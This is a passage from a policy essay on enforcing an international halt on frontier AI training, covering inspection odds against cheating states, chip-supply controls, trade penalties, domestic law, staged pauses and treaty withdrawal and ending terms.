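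How soon inspectors must catch a cheat depends on how long cheating takes. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause should take effect while a skilled team would still need a long time to reach a dangerous capability. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project. Their chance of finding it within n months is

q = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a cheat needs 12 months, q is 0.72, which is just enough in the first example above. If it needs only 4 months, q is 0.34, and inspectors would need a monthly chance of detection of about 26 per cent to reach 0.7. A threshold close to the danger therefore makes the inspectors' job harder and raises the leader's temptation. This is a strong argument for an early line with inspections, followed by a halt that begins while a cheat would still need a long time.

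According to Finke, states accepted intrusive international inspections of their nuclear facilities largely because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. If they believe less strongly in the dangers of AI, inspectors may get less access. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Their letter is some evidence that whistleblowers would come forward.

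### Chip supplies and trade penalties

In a 2026 article in Mint, three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the world could sustain a pause of a decade or more in training the most advanced AI models. They and their colleagues propose a "hardwired pause", under which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models. Manufacturers would still make chips that run only approved models, for example by building a model's design and weights into the chip itself. As the new chips spread, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to resume that training.

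Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine travels on about 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. A party that secretly trained a model well beyond today's best would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing ordinary commercial work. Chips that cannot train models also pay for themselves more easily during a pause, because the models built into them go out of date more slowly.

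The proposal would raise q, because a cheat would need a large stock of increasingly rare chips, and lower T, because the stock would shrink. But the academics accept that a pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips. They also worry that policymakers may lack the patience for long-term cooperation, and that the companies whose models everyone has to use could exploit their position. No one has tried such a pause, so these arguments rest on theory and the present supply chain.

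A halt that begins only when a model crosses a threshold can't rely on this method alone, because old chips keep working. If owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, 60 per cent of the original stock is still in use two years after manufacturers stop making training chips. The switch to new chips would have to begin at the treaty's early threshold, with inspections covering the old chips until they are replaced. Better training methods would also help cheats, because a secret project would need fewer chips each year.

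Trade penalties can also raise L, and Scher and colleagues would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with sanctions and visa bans. The ozone treaty's trade ban is the best evidence that trade measures work, although its members gained from enforcing it. Cutting off a great power would cost the others a lot, and cutting chip supplies does little to a leader that already has enough chips to finish its project. Such penalties are therefore likely to deter countries that are behind more than they deter the leader, which worries the others most.

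Trade law shows how to make penalties more reliable. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either side of a dispute could block a ruling, and members only ever authorised retaliation once. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization and reversed the rule: rulings and retaliation went ahead unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues see this as evidence that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The improvement did not last, because the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A treaty on AI should therefore keep its judges in office until successors arrive, as the model clause does for its panel.

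Penalties also require countries willing to impose them. Finke assumes that no party could switch off another's AI infrastructure, and concludes that parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Averell Schmidt finds evidence of a similar effect in treaties registered with the United Nations. After a country withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer later agreements with it, which he attributes to damaged relations between members. If he is right, a hundred members can punish a state more than ten can, even if the other ninety have no AI industry.

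### Benefits that a cheat would lose

Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits can attract states that are behind, as the ozone fund helped attract China and India. But they reduce a member's incentive to cheat less than one might expect, because a cheat keeps receiving them until it is caught. A benefit worth 20 raises the loss from being caught from 100 to 120, so in the first example q could fall from 0.70 to about 0.58.

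The leader needs shared infrastructure less, because it already has the best. Its main gain from the treaty is that its rivals stop too. Drafters could therefore give it something valuable that depends on its rivals taking part, such as reports from inspections inside their data centres. It would lose these reports if it withdrew or the others expelled it.

### Law passed at ratification

If parties write the halt into domestic law when they ratify, employees can report a company's violations to their own police. Downs and colleagues cite the European Community as an example of this kind of enforcement. Its law became part of its members' domestic law, and the members strengthened the court that applies it.

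Domestic institutions can also stop a government from leaving a treaty. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) describes South Africa's attempt to leave the International Criminal Court. The government gave notice in October 2016 but took it back in March 2017, after the country's High Court ruled that parliament had to approve the withdrawal first. In 2017, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's authority to give notice of leaving the European Union. Parliament granted it within weeks, so the ruling only delayed that exit.

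These protections vary by country. The constitutions of Moldova and Kosovo give parliament a role in ending treaties, but George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Even after such a withdrawal, a statute requiring companies to halt would remain American law until Congress repealed it. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) examines whether a treaty's duties can survive in domestic law after the state has left. The duties in an AI treaty should survive, so drafters could require parties to pass laws that do not lapse when the state gives notice of withdrawal.

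A court order is less likely to hold back a government that thinks its survival is at stake, and China's courts do not check its leaders as South Africa's did. Domestic law would therefore bind the United States more tightly than China, and American negotiators will probably notice this.

### Halting in small steps

If the parties divide the halt into four equal steps, each step is worth 12.5 to a state, and cheating on one gains it 30. If the others would still impose a loss of 100, q only has to be 0.175. But if they would impose a loss of only 25 for the smaller breach, the required q returns to 0.7, and the steps achieve nothing. Smaller steps help only if every party knows that breaking one would end the whole arrangement. Mitchell observes that a single violation may not seem worth a response, which is a good reason to doubt that the parties will know this.

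The steps also have to be equal, which may not be possible in AI research. If a secret month of training could bring a breakthrough, a state would gain far more than 30 by cheating on that step. Steps work best early, while no party is close enough to finish alone.

The idea has appeared in several forms. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that all frontier developers pause certain activities whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume after taking precautions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists domestic options in order of difficulty, beginning with a temporary compulsory pause on improving models. Companies could comply by using all their computing power to run models for customers. Scher and colleagues also propose building up their international agreement in stages.

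START and the treaties that followed it are the best precedent, because each side could watch the other reduce its weapons before reducing more of its own. But progress can reverse. Russia accused the United States of breaking the rules of New START and suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. Soon after an AI treaty takes effect, the parties could rehearse by jointly pausing training for a week or a month. This would cost relatively little, and inspectors would learn whether they could tell when a data centre had stopped training. If one great power couldn't convince the other that it had stopped for a week, both would find out while they still had time to improve their methods.

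### How a party may leave

A state can usually withdraw from a treaty instead of cheating. Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The texts mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | What happened |
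|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, with none taking effect before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1968 | Three months' notice, with an account of the "extraordinary events" | North Korea left in 2003, but many parties do not accept that it did |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, on the same grounds | The United States left in 2002 |
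| Biological weapons, 1972 | Three months' notice, on the same grounds | No party has left |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year's notice, after three years in force | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and later left again |
| Ban on nuclear weapons, 2017 | One year's notice, with no exit during an armed conflict | No party has left, and no nuclear power has joined |

Requiring "extraordinary events" for withdrawal rarely restrains a state much, because such treaties usually let the departing state judge for itself whether the events are serious enough (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). A waiting period can restrain it more. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and the country was out for only 107 days.

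Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the treaty that is well behind but suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre is in about four months, so members that had to wait longer to withdraw might fall behind. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

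Four months' notice is short compared with other treaties. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 international agreements. According to Helfer, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Finke reports that four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in their data, so roughly seven in ten are longer. Helfer gives six or twelve months as the usual periods. These figures mainly describe treaties between two states, which made up most of the sample.

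A right to withdraw can help a treaty attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes it as insurance for a state that fears the others may leave or circumstances may change. A long notice period protects members from sudden departures, which may also make a state more willing to join alongside its rivals. In *Taking Stock*, Helfer cites Koremenos's finding that treaties whose members are tempted to cheat, as they would be under a halt on AI, tend to have longer notice periods.

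With a short notice period, a state can stay in a deferred treaty while its duties require little and leave just before they become demanding. Suppose a halt starts when models reach a time horizon of 200 hours, and that horizons double every four months. A state that must give four months' notice can wait until models reach 100 hours to decide whether to leave. If it must give twelve months' notice, it has to decide at 25 hours, when the danger may still seem distant and leaving would be harder to justify. Its duties continue during the notice period, and it remains responsible for breaches.

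A treaty can protect its members against the outsider that worries Finke without a short notice period for withdrawal. Under the last paragraph of the model activation clause, a party can depart from the halt after 60 days of consultation if the panel finds that an outsider has a dangerous model. Drafters could widen this exception to cover an outsider that is verifiably building the capacity to train one. Members could then accept twelve months' notice for leaving the treaty without losing that protection.

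Drafters could also stop a state from legally withdrawing after the warning comes. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war let a state withdraw with a year's notice, but if it gives notice while at war, the withdrawal has no effect until there is peace. An AI treaty could have a similar rule. Notice given after a model crosses the early line would take effect only when the panel has either ruled out a crossing or declared the halt over. The state would stay legally bound when it most wants to leave. A government could still stop complying, but it would be in breach, and the others could impose penalties without arguing over whether its notice was valid.

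Some states will refuse to sign because of this rule, perhaps including the most important ones. The United States is unlikely to accept a treaty it cannot leave, and it may insist on a right to withdraw if its "supreme interests" are at stake, as the missile treaties allowed. Negotiators could then require a withdrawing state to give all parties its reasons and hold a vote in its legislature before the withdrawal takes effect.

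Leaving out the exit clause would make the law less certain, because the parties could disagree about whether the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, one of the United Nations lawyers drafting the rule on treaties without exit clauses, listed disarmament treaties among those that no state could leave on its own. Other drafters disagreed with his list, and the final rule omits it. A party to a halt on AI could argue that the treaty is about trade or technology, while its rivals would call it a disarmament treaty.

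### How the halt itself should end

A halt is harder to keep if states think it may never end. Suppose a state loses 10 for each month it halts and avoids harm worth 150. If it expects the halt to last 10 months, V, its net benefit from the halt, is 50. If it expects 15 months, V is zero, and penalties alone must outweigh any gain from cheating.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but Finke points out that developers could spend the halt preparing for the day it expires, and would know when to lobby governments against renewal. He considers several safety conditions for ending the halt instead, such as a model that no tester can trick into producing harmful output, or an AI system whose workings researchers can fully explain. The organisation judging such a condition might be too cautious ever to declare it met, or so lax that it does so too soon.

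Finke would limit training compute from the start and have the parties agree later on the conditions for relaxing the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose these conditions. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. He takes the Vienna ozone convention as a model, though that convention deferred the limits themselves.

A party that wants the limit to end would have little reason to agree on conditions, because it could wait out the five years and refuse an extension. Drafters could remove this advantage by making the extension automatic unless two-thirds of the parties vote against it. They could also require the organisation to publish yearly progress reports, so that governments could estimate how much longer the halt would last. The halt in the model clause ends when the panel finds the required safeguards in place.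 Annex B must list these safeguards before any government signs, so the leader could start working on them years before it had to stop.
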